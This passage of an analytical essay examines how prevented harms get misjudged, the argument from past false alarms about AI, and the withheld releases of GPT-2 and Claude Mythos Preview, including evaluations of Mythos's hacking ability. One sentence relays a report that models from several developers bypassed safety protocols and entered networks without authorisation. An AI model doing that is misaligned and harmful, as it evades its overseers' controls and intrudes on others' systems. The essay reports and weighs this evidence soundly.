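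People disagree even about how loss of control would happen. Incidents with existing systems are evidence about those systems, and they can reveal a kind of failure that nobody expected, as the Antarctic ozone hole did. To extrapolate from these incidents to a catastrophe, however, a modeller would have to assume how a much more capable system behaves without its safeguards. People who disagree about the danger disagree about that assumption, so the simulation's result would depend on which assumption the modeller chose.

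## Why prevented harms are misjudged, and the argument from past false alarms

People who judge a danger afterwards already know how things turned out and find it hard to set that knowledge aside. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this in *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975). He gave people a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814 and asked how likely each of four possible endings had been. Readers who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while readers who had heard that the British won gave it 57%. Other groups, told that the Gurkhas had won or that the war had ended in stalemate, also rated the ending they had heard as more likely than the uninformed readers did.

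Some of this shift may be reasonable, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. But Fischhoff also asked people to answer as if they did not know the outcome, and they still overestimated its probability, an error called hindsight bias. Someone who remembers that the lights stayed on in January 2000 will tend to think that anybody could have predicted it in 1998. After a disaster, the same bias makes the people who failed to predict it look careless.

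Outcome bias affects how people judge the decision itself. In one case from *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), a physician goes ahead with heart surgery on a 55-year-old man. The operation would raise his life expectancy by five years, but it kills 8% of patients. Students judged such decisions more favorably when the patient survived than when he died, although the odds were the same. When asked, students said that outcomes should not count.

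Baron and Hershey also found that students rated a gamble more highly when the option the gambler had turned down ended badly. With prevention, nobody sees how the rejected option would have ended. People see that no harm occurred and that the measures cost money. Someone who focuses on the absence of harm will probably overrate the decision, while someone who focuses on the cost will probably underrate it. Outcome bias can therefore lead to false credit as easily as to the preparedness paradox.

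People also tend to treat near misses as successes. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk* (2008), Dillon and Tinsley asked participants to assess the manager of a space mission that had failed, succeeded, or succeeded only by luck. Participants rated the lucky manager much like the successful one and well above the one who failed, although the lucky and failed managers had made the same decisions. Other participants played a game in which they chose whether to drive a Mars rover through dangerous weather. Those who knew the rover had survived earlier storms were more willing to drive on.

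Dillon and Tinsley had told the players the chance of damage, so surviving earlier storms should not have affected the players' decisions. If the chance had been unknown, surviving a few storms would have been evidence of safety. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) found that people became less complacent when the description of a near miss stressed how close the harm had come.

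None of these experiments tests the preparedness paradox, because none varies the mitigation. A direct test would give everybody the same warning and the same quiet outcome, but tell only some of them that an effective mitigation was in place. Under Bayes' rule, with the numbers used earlier, belief in the danger should fall from 50% to 17% if nobody did anything, but only to 48% if the mitigation removed nine-tenths of the risk. If participants knew about the mitigation and their belief still fell to 20%, they would be showing the preparedness paradox, whereas a rise above 50% would be the opposite mistake.

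### What voters reward

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares federal disaster spending in American counties with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for relief spending after a disaster but not for spending on preparedness, even though the paper estimates that each dollar spent on preparedness avoided about $15 of later damage. Presidents therefore have an electoral incentive to favor relief over preparedness.

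This does not show that voters thought the danger was unreal. People know when they have received relief, but many people protected by a stronger drain have never heard of the drain. Voters who have heard of it usually cannot tell whether it was necessary, and if they rewarded every measure that preceded a quiet year, they would also reward useless ones.

### Who gains from each verdict

Quiggin, the economist who thought most of the Year 2000 spending was wasted, argued that people who urge action risk little. If the harm occurs, they can say they warned of it, and if it does not, they can say the action worked. An official who advised against acting has no such excuse when things go wrong. Quiggin's argument holds when people heed the warning. If they ignore it and nothing happens, that counts against whoever gave it.

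Opponents of the action can also interpret the lack of harm in their favor by calling the money wasted, and whoever paid has a motive to agree. eWeek's *Some Perspective 5 Years After Y2K* (2005) blamed the exaggeration mostly on consulting fees. But Quiggin had publicly doubted the danger in 1999, so a verdict of waste also proved him right. When people act and no harm follows, neither side has to admit a mistake.

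The dispute over AI includes similar accusations. In September 2026 researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI might kill everyone by the end of the decade. According to Townhall's *Jensen Huang Calls AI Doom 'Complete Nonsense'* (2026), Huang, the head of chip company Nvidia, told a conference that AI companies benefit from such fear, asking, "And what better way to create demand than to create a problem?" Pitcher's *AI alarmism is all too human* (2026) similarly claimed that whenever AI drops out of the news, somebody from the industry says it will kill us all, because attention brings investment. Townhall's *Panic-Induced AI Regulations Are Backfiring* (2026) also alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants regulation because he is better placed than smaller rivals to shape it.

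The reply is that people in the industry also gain from playing dangers down. Huang called the end of humanity "complete nonsense", and his company sells chips to AI developers, who would buy fewer if governments slowed them down. The venture capital firm a16z, which invests in AI, assures readers that AI is not killer software. A developer that fears lawsuits, strict rules or nervous customers also has a reason to play dangers down. A company may even play up one danger while playing down another, since it might well prefer to discuss a distant catastrophe rather than a present fault. The science-policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, quoted in Prospect, warns that regulation built around "a future fantasy" neglects the technology already in use.

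The charge that the warnings are advertising also fits some people better than others. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about the dangers, and he had no product to promote. The philosopher Carissa Véliz makes the charge more carefully in The Irish Times, suggesting that for some people the warnings may be a marketing strategy "at least in part".

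Even a purely commercial motive for a warning is no reason to think the danger is false. If a company would issue the same warning whether or not the danger was real, the warning shouldn't change a reader's belief in either direction. A warning that costs the company money is better evidence that the danger is real, although critics dismissed even the decisions to hold back the models GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview as publicity.

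### The argument from past false alarms

Many sceptics rely less on motives than on history. John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University and the Cato Institute, has written books arguing that Americans exaggerate the dangers of terrorism and nuclear weapons. His *Artificial Intelligence and the persistent survival of cosmic alarmism* (2026) places AI at the end of a long list of failed warnings. After the First World War, a British prime minister expected the next war to wipe out European civilisation. In 1979 the political scientist Hans Morgenthau declared a nuclear world war inevitable. In Mueller's account, later alarmists moved on to Japan, China and terrorism, and then to AI.

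James Lewis of CSIS, a Washington policy institute, makes the same case more bluntly in its *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*. He calls AI the latest in a series of panics, "all of which have proven to be wrong". The Year 2000 problem is a common example. *Hype about AI is overblown* (Palo Alto Daily Post, 2023) made the comparison, and Smith put it in a headline in November 2026, *The A.I. scare is the new Y2K, a new perspective*.

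Set out in full, the argument needs something like these premises:

1. People have often warned that a technology would cause a catastrophe.
2. The catastrophes did not happen.
3. If a catastrophe did not happen, the warning was false.
4. The warnings on the list are a fair sample of all such warnings.
5. The warning about AI is of the same kind.

The conclusion is that the warning about AI is probably false. Nobody disputes that there have been many warnings, but each of the other premises has problems.

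### Which alarms were false

Some of the catastrophes did happen, but on a smaller scale than predicted. The war the British feared came in 1939 and killed about 7% of Europe's population, according to Ben Landau-Taylor's Palladium essay *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026). Civilisation survived, so the prediction was wrong as stated, but a government that had ignored it would have made a terrible mistake.

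Lewis's list of false alarms includes an even odder example. In 2019 a pundit said the next pandemic would kill tens of millions of people in a short time, and Lewis objects that Covid-19 killed 7 million in three years. That figure counts only reported deaths, and the World Health Organization estimated nearly 15 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, despite lockdowns and vaccines. The pundit may have overestimated the toll, but a pandemic began within about a year of the warning.

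In other cases people removed the danger. Landau-Taylor mentions smog, acid rain and the chemicals that destroy ozone, and says industry solved these problems in its normal operation. But he also says that most wealthy countries mandated the improvements. Mueller approvingly quotes a New York Times editorial's claim that society "can restrain a dangerous innovation once it decides to". If that explains why a catastrophe did not happen, the innovation was dangerous and the warning was right. Lewis exempts nuclear war from his list because he considers it a real danger that countries reduced by dismantling weapons. Mueller, however, treats warnings of nuclear war as leading examples of alarmism.

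| Warning | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of millions will starve in the 1970s | Food production outran population | False |
| The next war will wipe out European civilisation | A war killed about 7% of Europeans | Wrong about the scale, right about the danger |
| A pandemic will kill tens of millions | Covid-19 killed several million at least | Largely right |
| CFCs will destroy the ozone layer | Governments restricted them after measurable damage | Real and prevented |
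| Computers will fail at the start of 2000 | Programmers repaired many systems, and unrepaired ones mostly coped | Catastrophe false, moderate harm partly prevented |
| A nuclear world war is coming | None so far | Prediction of certain war unsupported, size of the danger disputed |
| A nuclear war would darken and cool the Earth | There has been no such war | Untested |

Two of these forecasts were especially bad because they ruled out prevention. Paul Ehrlich wrote in *The Population Bomb* (1968) that people would starve despite any emergency programmes, and Morgenthau thought that nothing could stop the war. Neither could later claim that people had avoided the disaster by heeding his warning. Most people who warn about AI are describing what could happen if nobody acts, although the public may not hear it that way. Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică*, relaying a New York Times essay, remarks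 that even a warning meant to avert a fate looks more like a prophecy.

Mueller complains that AI alarmists are more cagey than Morgenthau. He writes that if they give humanity a 10% chance of dying out within a decade and humanity survives, they can claim to have been "90 percent right". He is correct that survival would barely test their forecast. With a 10% chance of harm, as in the earlier calculation, seeing no harm lowers belief in the danger only from 50% to 47%. Survival would therefore do little to vindicate Mueller either.

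### Which alarms get onto the list

A list of false alarms can't show how often warnings are wrong, because it leaves out the warnings that were right. In 1898 a British factory inspector, Lucy Deane, reported that asbestos dust was harming workers. In 1925 the physician Alice Hamilton warned against adding lead to petrol, and in 1945 Alexander Fleming warned that careless use of penicillin would breed resistant bacteria. All three were right, but people remember these cases as disasters or scandals, so they seldom think of them as warnings.

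Counting prevented harms as false alarms makes warnings look less reliable than they were. Suppose that experts issue 20 warnings, of which 3 come true, 5 concern real dangers that people prevent, and 12 are false. The share of false alarms is 60%. A writer who also counts the 5 prevented dangers as false alarms gets 17 out of 20, or 85%. If he leaves out the 3 warnings that came true, he gets 17 out of 17, or 100%.

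A defender of the argument may answer that asbestos never threatened civilisation, and that warnings about AI should be compared with other predictions of the end of the world. Those predictions have all failed, but if one had come true, nobody would have been left to record it. Humanity's long survival is evidence against old dangers, but it is only weak evidence about a new technology.

Anyone can also list reassurances that turned out to be wrong, as the blogger Scott Alexander does in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*. In 2022 the critic Gary Marcus found that early GPT models failed at sums such as adding one trophy to two. Alexander expected larger models to overcome such failures, but the psychologist Steven Pinker doubted it. GPT-4 then did the sum easily. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, remains sceptical of Alexander's estimate of a one-in-five to one-in-three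 chance that AI will wipe out humanity. Pinker's earlier mistakes are a reason to distrust his forecasts of what models will be able to do, but they do not show that Alexander's estimate is right. Similarly, Townhall's column on Amodei's motives lists Amodei's failed predictions, but those do not show that AI is safe.

### Whether AI resembles the earlier cases

The argument is stronger when the warning is about jobs. Higgins (2026), in *Don't Panic*, points out that most people worked on farms 150 years ago, and that machines took over most of this work without causing widespread unemployment. Nobody prevented the mechanisation of farming, so the outcome is a fair test of the fear that machines would leave people without work. If mass unemployment had followed, there would also have been plenty of people left to record it. The remaining question is whether AI will leave people as much other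 work as farm machinery did.

The comparison with the Year 2000 problem is much weaker. Programmers knew exactly what the fault was and when it would matter, and they could see its effects by setting a clock forward. AI has no such date, and researchers disagree about how a catastrophe would happen and what would prevent it. These differences make it harder to dismiss the danger and also to expose a false alarm. Landau-Taylor thinks people usually lose interest in a predicted apocalypse after twenty or thirty years, without settling whether the argument was sound. In *AI Is the Y2K Crisis, Only This Time It's Real*, the columnist Peggy Noonan accepts that the Year 2000 problem was a false alarm but denies that AI is another.

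It is also unclear whether alarms like this one are routine. Milton Mueller of Georgia Tech believes that fears of an all-powerful AI are misplaced. But according to TUN's *Georgia Tech Scholar*, in four decades of studying information technology he had never before seen a technology treated as a sign of coming doom.

Landau-Taylor concedes that each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits. He also discounts a prediction's popularity, because the public has a large appetite for stories about the end of the world and experts often move too quickly from "this is possible" to "this is coming soon". This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats widespread fear as evidence, but it does not help much in judging a specific claim about what a model can do.

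Some sceptics do make claims about the technology itself. Bhide, in *The New Emperor's Old Clothes*, argues that AI resembles telephony and vaccines, which developed slowly, more than it resembles nuclear weapons. If he is right, people should have time to notice and repair most faults. Truthout's *AI Techno-Utopianism and Doomsday Threats Distract From Big Tech's Current Harms* also rejects the fear of superintelligence, but it reports that in 2026 models from several developers bypassed safety protocols and entered networks without authorisation. Investigators can study those intrusions, and how quickly the developers stopped them, without deciding whether Morgenthau was an alarmist.

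## Models held back from release: GPT-2 and Claude Mythos Preview

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, but both companies declined to release their models because they feared people would misuse them. The two cases left different kinds of evidence about whether those fears were justified. OpenAI eventually released GPT-2 to the public, so we can look at what happened afterwards. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to find security flaws in other people's software, and outsiders can check whether those flaws existed.

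### What OpenAI feared

GPT-2 continued whatever text a user gave it. OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages, and the largest version had 1.5 billion parameters. In *Better language models and their implications*, published on 14 February 2019, OpenAI listed four malicious uses it could imagine: generating misleading news articles, impersonating others online, automating abusive or faked posts on social media, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or other sensitive information).

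OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version. It called the decision an experiment and said it was not sure the decision was right. It knew that some other researchers could reproduce the full model, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field time to discuss what such models might do.

In May the company turned this refusal into a staged release. It would publish larger and larger versions and look for misuse in between:

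| Month in 2019 | Parameters | Share of the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% |
| May | 355 million | About a quarter |
| August | 774 million | About half |
| November | 1.5 billion | All of it |

Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, described the reaction to GPT-2 among academics who study language processing as largely negative. They said the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except to attract media attention.

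A leak can also cut a staged release short. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion. In 2022, its developer first offered access through its own servers, and somebody leaked the parameters 12 days later.

### What OpenAI had found by November

Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI took the small increase between the last two as a reason to release the full model. This argument considered only the marginal risk over a version OpenAI had itself released three months before, so it leaves open how much risk the four stages added in total.

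An earlier Cornell study had tested GPT-2 as a propagandist might use it, with a person generating several articles and picking out the good ones. According to OpenAI, 72% of one group of readers judged these credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute trained GPT-2 further on extremist writing from four ideologies and found that it could then produce propaganda for each. GPT-2 therefore provided at least part of the means to cause harm.

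OpenAI also built a detector that recognised the full model's text about 95% of the time. The company had estimated in August that a usable detector would need to be at least 99.9% accurate. To see why, suppose 100 of 10,000 posts are machine-written and the detector is wrong about 5% of posts of either kind. It will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 human ones, so 84% of the posts it flags will be human-written. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag nearly all of the machine-written posts and only about 10 human ones.

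This matters for judging the outcome, because people who cannot reliably recognise machine-written text may also fail to notice its misuse. OpenAI looked for misuse mainly by watching websites and forums where people had organised disinformation or harassment before. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, the company's full report, sorted the possible culprits into three groups:

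- **People with little skill and few resources.** Some discussed misusing GPT-2, but they understood little about the technology, and the talk had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted it.
- **Moderately skilled programmers.** Some built tools that let people use GPT-2 on discussion sites. OpenAI found no sign of anyone writing code for a spam or phishing operation.
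- **States and other well-resourced groups.** OpenAI knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models, but it could not observe what such groups did.

In November OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far" and acknowledged that it could not be aware of every threat. The finding is good evidence about people who plan misuse on public forums, but poor evidence about the third group, which OpenAI considered the most likely to have both the resources and the motive to misuse the model.

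### What the full release shows

From November 2019 anybody could download GPT-2 and use it without restriction, so the withholding can't explain a lack of harm after that date. In the earlier calculation's terms, the mitigation was by then about zero percent effective, and that is when a lack of harm is the strongest evidence against a danger.

Jack Clark, who was OpenAI's policy director in 2019 and later co-founded Anthropic, looked back at the decision after five years in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He wrote that every misuse on OpenAI's list had happened, but mostly with much better models that came out far later. The harm also seemed to him less significant than OpenAI had expected. The most disruptive use, filling the internet with low-grade text to make money, was not on the list.

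Models built outside OpenAI strengthen this evidence. By August 2019 OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a similar model with 8.3 billion parameters. Late that month MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019) quoted Vanya Cohen, a recent Brown University graduate who had recreated an open-source version. Withholding GPT-2 therefore kept this kind of model from the general public for about six months, and some organisations had one sooner. If such models had been very dangerous, any of them could have caused harm.

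Because replications had already made a similar model public, OpenAI's final release in November would have changed little even if the technology had been dangerous. To judge the danger, an investigator should instead compare the periods before and after anyone first published such a model.

The lack of reported misuse after GPT-2's full release in November 2019 is imperfect evidence of what would have happened if OpenAI had released the full model in February. By November, researchers had built detectors and newspapers had warned the public about machine-written text. But press coverage and a detector that was wrong one time in twenty could hardly have made a grave danger harmless. Secret use by governments is harder to rule out.

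Clark's explanation for the delay in misuse is more convincing. OpenAI had asked what a malicious organisation as skilled as OpenAI could do, but very few organisations have those skills. Most would-be fraudsters couldn't use a file of parameters, and misuse spread once companies offered models through interfaces that anybody could operate.

Language models therefore did come to help people deceive others, but later than feared. The fear was probably mistaken about GPT-2 itself. Withholding GPT-2 can have prevented at most about six months of misuse, and few people seem to have misused it afterwards.

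Withholding GPT-2 may have backfired. Clark suspects that fewer people would have copied the model if OpenAI had published it, because some people copied it to prove the company wrong. The Brown group published its model partly to show that it could, which gives this view some support. But Solaiman and colleagues also report effects in the other direction. A student in Munich who had replicated GPT-2 planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers, and Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI held back some of their own models. Nobody can know how many copies people would have made if OpenAI had said nothing.

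A longer restriction would have failed anyway because training GPT-2 became so much cheaper. Clark cites an estimate that it cost about $50,000 in 2019 and calculates that it cost about $250 by 2024.

### The dispute over GPT-2 in 2025

In March 2025, OpenAI wrote in *How we think about safety and alignment* that it had once expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system as capable as a person at all mental work, to arrive in a sudden jump. On that view, developers have to practise for the jump by treating weak systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power", which OpenAI said it had done with GPT-2. It now expected gradual progress, so it thought the best way to make the next model safe was to release the current one and learn from how people used it.

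Miles Brundage, who had worked on the GPT-2 release and later led OpenAI's policy research, replied that the company was rewriting history (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*). He said that OpenAI had released the model incrementally and shared lessons at each step, and that many security experts had thanked it. He said none of this depended on expecting a sudden jump. He also feared that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which "you need overwhelming evidence of imminent dangers" before acting on a concern.

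The 2019 documents mostly support Brundage about the motive. The February announcement lists ordinary misuses such as spam, does not mention a sudden jump, and describes safety concerns that OpenAI expected to grow over time. But his account simplifies the events, because OpenAI adopted the staged release only in May. In February it had promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months.

Brundage's complaint about the burden of proof is fair to the passage on GPT-2 but less fair to OpenAI's whole statement, which he mostly praised. Elsewhere in the statement, OpenAI says it aims to apply mitigations early, even before risks have fully developed.

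Neither side's account settles whether the caution was proportionate, nor does the fact that GPT-2 turned out fairly harmless. Suppose that delaying a model costs $1 million and has a 2% chance of preventing $100 million in damage from misuse. A developer that delays 100 such models spends $100 million and prevents about $200 million in damage. The policy is a good one, but about 98 of the delays prevent nothing, and a critic can cite any of them as evidence that the caution was unnecessary.

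To defend the GPT-2 decision in this way, OpenAI would have needed some estimate of the 2%. Clark concedes that it had done too few experiments to justify each fear. It had compared synthetic news with real news, but it had run no experiment to support the claim that people would use GPT-2 to impersonate others. In the decision's favour, it required little sacrifice and OpenAI presented it as provisional, but there was little evidence for it.

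GPT-2 is also a poor guide to later models. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative told Nolan that learning from each release works best when developers release often and change little each time. If the next model is very different, the fact that the last one was harmless is weak evidence that the new one will be harmless too.

### Anthropic's claims in April 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is a general-purpose model that turned out to be unusually good at finding vulnerabilities (software flaws that an attacker can use) and writing exploits (programs that use those flaws). Anthropic said in *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026) that such models could now surpass all but the most skilled people at both. It also said that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser.

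Anthropic did not plan to make Claude Mythos Preview generally available. It gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software, so that they could find and fix flaws in their own software before attackers had similar tools. Withholding the model slows attackers down, and the defenders' fixes remove flaws that attackers would use.

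The announcement included examples that outsiders could check because the software's maintainers had already released fixes. One flaw had been in the operating system OpenBSD for 27 years and let an attacker crash any machine running it. Another had been in a widely used video program for 16 years, although automated tests had run the faulty line of code five million times.

Anthropic published cryptographic hashes (short fingerprints of a text) for many still-unrepaired flaws. When the company later reveals the details, anyone can confirm that they match the hashes and that Anthropic therefore had them in April, but this doesn't show that the flaws matter.

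The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, ran its own tests on the model. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises. It was also the first model to take over an entire simulated company network, completing the 32-step attack in 3 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

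The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from its predecessors at a time when such abilities were already improving rapidly. But the institute tested the model on a simulated network with no active defenders or security monitoring. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* reports that the institute could not determine whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

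In May a newer version completed the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts and a second one, which no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). AISI had estimated in February that abilities of this kind were doubling every 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had both substantially exceeded that trend, but that it was unclear whether this was a one-time jump or a change in the trend.

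### Whether the flaws were real

Anthropic published its first detailed figures on 22 May, in an update that was also called Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The partners had together found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software. Anthropic had also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anybody can read and which volunteers often maintain. The model reported 23,019 possible flaws there and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. People had worked through only some of these:

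| Stage, for flaws in open-source software | Number |
|---|---|
| Rated high or critical by the model | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Found to be real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

Independent security firms did most of the checking. About 91% of the flaws they checked were real, though the model had overrated the severity of many. Anthropic estimated that nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 flaws would prove to be of high or critical severity, which assumes that the flaws people checked first resemble the rest. The 530 reports also include some flaws that only a Claude model had rated.

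Sceptics criticised the last row. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the vulnerabilities had been patched and that there was "something fishy about the data". *Claude Mythos & Project Glasswing* (Ottenheimer, 2026) compared the 75 patches with all 23,019 findings, a ratio of 0.3%. That ratio is misleading because maintainers had not yet heard of most of those findings. They had patched 14% of the 530 serious flaws reported to them.

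The low patch rate of 14% is weak evidence that the flaws were trivial. Maintainers usually get 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw, and much of that time remained. Some had asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up. Anthropic also said that serious flaws took two weeks on average to patch. If that average counts only finished patches, it understates the true time, because the slowest repairs were not yet done.

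People also disagree about what counts as a flaw. Anthropic reported that Mozilla had found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of the Firefox browser while testing the model. Ottenheimer could match only about three of them to Mozilla's public security notices. The Year 2000 surveys had a similar problem, because a device could fail a test and still do its job.

### Whether anyone could check the claims

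Schneier's main complaint was that Anthropic withheld the details and in effect said "trust us". He also said it was "just not true" that Mythos Preview was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. A commenter, Chris Drake, pointed out that Schneier could not say this either without the missing data.

Anthropic had a good reason for secrecy, since attackers can exploit a published flaw until people install the patch. But it also protected Anthropic's claims from criticism while the company was attracting customers and, according to Ottenheimer, preparing to sell shares to the public. Ottenheimer said that a list of verified flaws, with the steps needed to reproduce them, would substantiate the claims. Specifying that evidence is the kind of advance commitment that Herley wanted from people who make claims about security.

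The sceptics also had positive evidence. Ottenheimer reports that the security firm AISLE tested eight open-weight models on a flaw Anthropic had publicised, and that all eight detected it. Niels Provos, the engineer who wrote the faulty OpenBSD code, found the flaw again with older and cheaper models. Detecting a flaw is easier for someone who already knows where it is, so these results do not show that the models would have found it unaided. But Provos's system also found previously unknown flaws, to which this objection does not apply.

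AISI, which had no product to sell, ran its own tests comparing Mythos Preview with other models. Its results are the best evidence that Mythos Preview was better at carrying out attacks. They do not show that it was much better at finding flaws, which was Schneier's point.

If cheap models can do most of what Mythos Preview did, withholding it achieved little, because attackers could already use the others. Ottenheimer treats the cheap models' abilities as a reason to doubt Anthropic's warning. They do undermine the claim that Mythos Preview was uniquely dangerous, but they would also mean the world's software is in greater danger, because the tools would already be public.

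### Whether attackers would have used the flaws

A real flaw harms nobody until someone uses it. On 20 May the Reuters reporter AJ Vicens wrote that early fears about Mythos Preview were looking overstated, and gave several reasons from people who work in security:

- Isaac Evans, the head of the security firm Semgrep, called the model "a real technical advance" but said that nobody yet knew how its abilities would translate into actual attacks.
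- An experienced researcher with early access said that AI had been finding more bugs than people could handle for months or years. The hard part was to confirm them, rank them and fix them without breaking anything.
- Anthony Grieco of Cisco, one of the launch partners, said that users needed a lot of computing power and well-designed surrounding software to get the most out of the model.
- Cynthia Kaiser, a former FBI official, said that criminals had become very good without AI and that most attacks still did not involve it.

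The practitioners argued from how attacks work and what already limits them. These are better reasons than a month without a wave of Mythos attacks would have been. Only about 50 organisations had access to the model at the time, so a quiet month was to be expected even if Anthropic was right.

Some of the reasons are temporary, however. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street expected people to overcome the technical barriers quickly. The early user said that Mythos Preview found more than earlier models did and needed simpler instructions, which lowers the skill an attacker needs. Kaiser's point concerns attackers who are already skilled, but a better tool may help unskilled attackers most.

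The age of the flaws is evidence in both directions. If attackers had a one-in-ten chance each year of finding and visibly using the OpenBSD flaw, it would have had only about a 6% chance of lasting 27 years, so human attackers were unlikely to find it soon. The figure is little evidence about the thousands of other flaws, because Anthropic picked out an especially old one, and the flaws that survive longest are the hardest to find. But those 27 years passed before anybody had a model that could find such a flaw, and Anthropic feared what would happen once somebody did.

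The realistic baseline is therefore that somebody would probably have found many of these flaws within a year or two as models improved. It matters whether that would have been a defender or a criminal. Vicens mentions that on 11 May Google announced the first known case of a major cybercrime group using AI to discover an unknown flaw, which the group planned to exploit on a large scale. So at least one group had the intention and a sufficient tool, but one case doesn't establish how often this happens, or that criminals would have found any of the Project Glasswing flaws next.

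Investigators could learn more from organisations that install a patch late, as some shops did with CyberCash's upgrade before the year 2000. If attackers break into many of them through a flaw that Mythos Preview found, the flaw was worth attacking. Counting those break-ins would still overstate what the patch prevented, because attackers can learn where the flaw was from the published patch.

### The record since May

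Anthropic widened access gradually. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026), it announced that it was adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It said that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards strong enough for a general release. The US government also issued an export control directive that suspended all access to two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

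By 6 October Anthropic had a programme with three levels of access for security professionals. Those who qualify can use its most capable models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, with fewer of the filters that block risky requests. Anthropic had moved from withholding one model from the public to deciding who may use which abilities. This makes the effect of withholding harder to judge, because a period with few attacks could now be due to the filters, the vetting of users, the repaired software or a lack of capable attackers.

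Repair was the slowest step, at least for the volunteers who maintain open-source software. Companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched over 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic said the companies were faster mainly because they were repairing their own code, whereas open-source maintainers have to receive a report and find time to act on it. Finding a flaw may even add to the danger until someone repairs it, because a list of unrepaired flaws would be valuable to anyone who stole it.

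### What each case leaves to examine

If OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 did stop someone from flooding a website with fake reviews in the spring of 2019, an investigator would have no reviews or drafts to find. That person may not have known what GPT-2 could have done for him. But anyone can still test the OpenBSD flaw on an old copy of the system.

Mythos Preview therefore leaves much better evidence about the means of harm. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* makes this contrast, and it quotes the developer Simon Willison, who thought that calling a model too dangerous was a great way to create buzz but expected the caution to be warranted this time. GPT-2 leaves better evidence about whether people would have done much harm, because its developer removed the restriction and years have passed. The four meanings of "real" give different verdicts:

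| Claim | GPT-2 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| The means of harm existed | Partly: it wrote credible news and propaganda, but few people could use it well | Yes: outsiders confirmed many of the flaws, and AISI confirmed that it could attack undefended networks |
| Serious harm had a substantial chance of happening | Probably not, judging by what followed its release | Unknown, since nobody has measured how often attackers would have found and used the flaws |
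| The evidence at the time justified the fear | Weakly, since OpenAI had tested few of the misuses it listed | Largely, though how much this one model added to the danger is in dispute |
| The harm would have happened without the restriction | Very probably not on a large scale | Unknown |

Anthropic has made one forecast that could fill some of the gaps in the right-hand column. On 2 June it said that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, between December 2026 and June 2027, and that they might release them without adequate safeguards, which could make attacks much more frequent. If that happens, investigators can compare software that Anthropic and its partners had scanned with software that nobody had. The comparison will need care, because Anthropic chose the most important software first and attackers may prefer it too. Still, if attacks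 rose mainly on unrepaired programs, that would be good evidence that the repairs prevented harm. If capable models spread without safeguards and attacks barely rose even on unrepaired programs, Anthropic's fear would look much as OpenAI's fear about GPT-2 does now.

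## Feared misuse that has not appeared on the feared scale: elections and biological weapons

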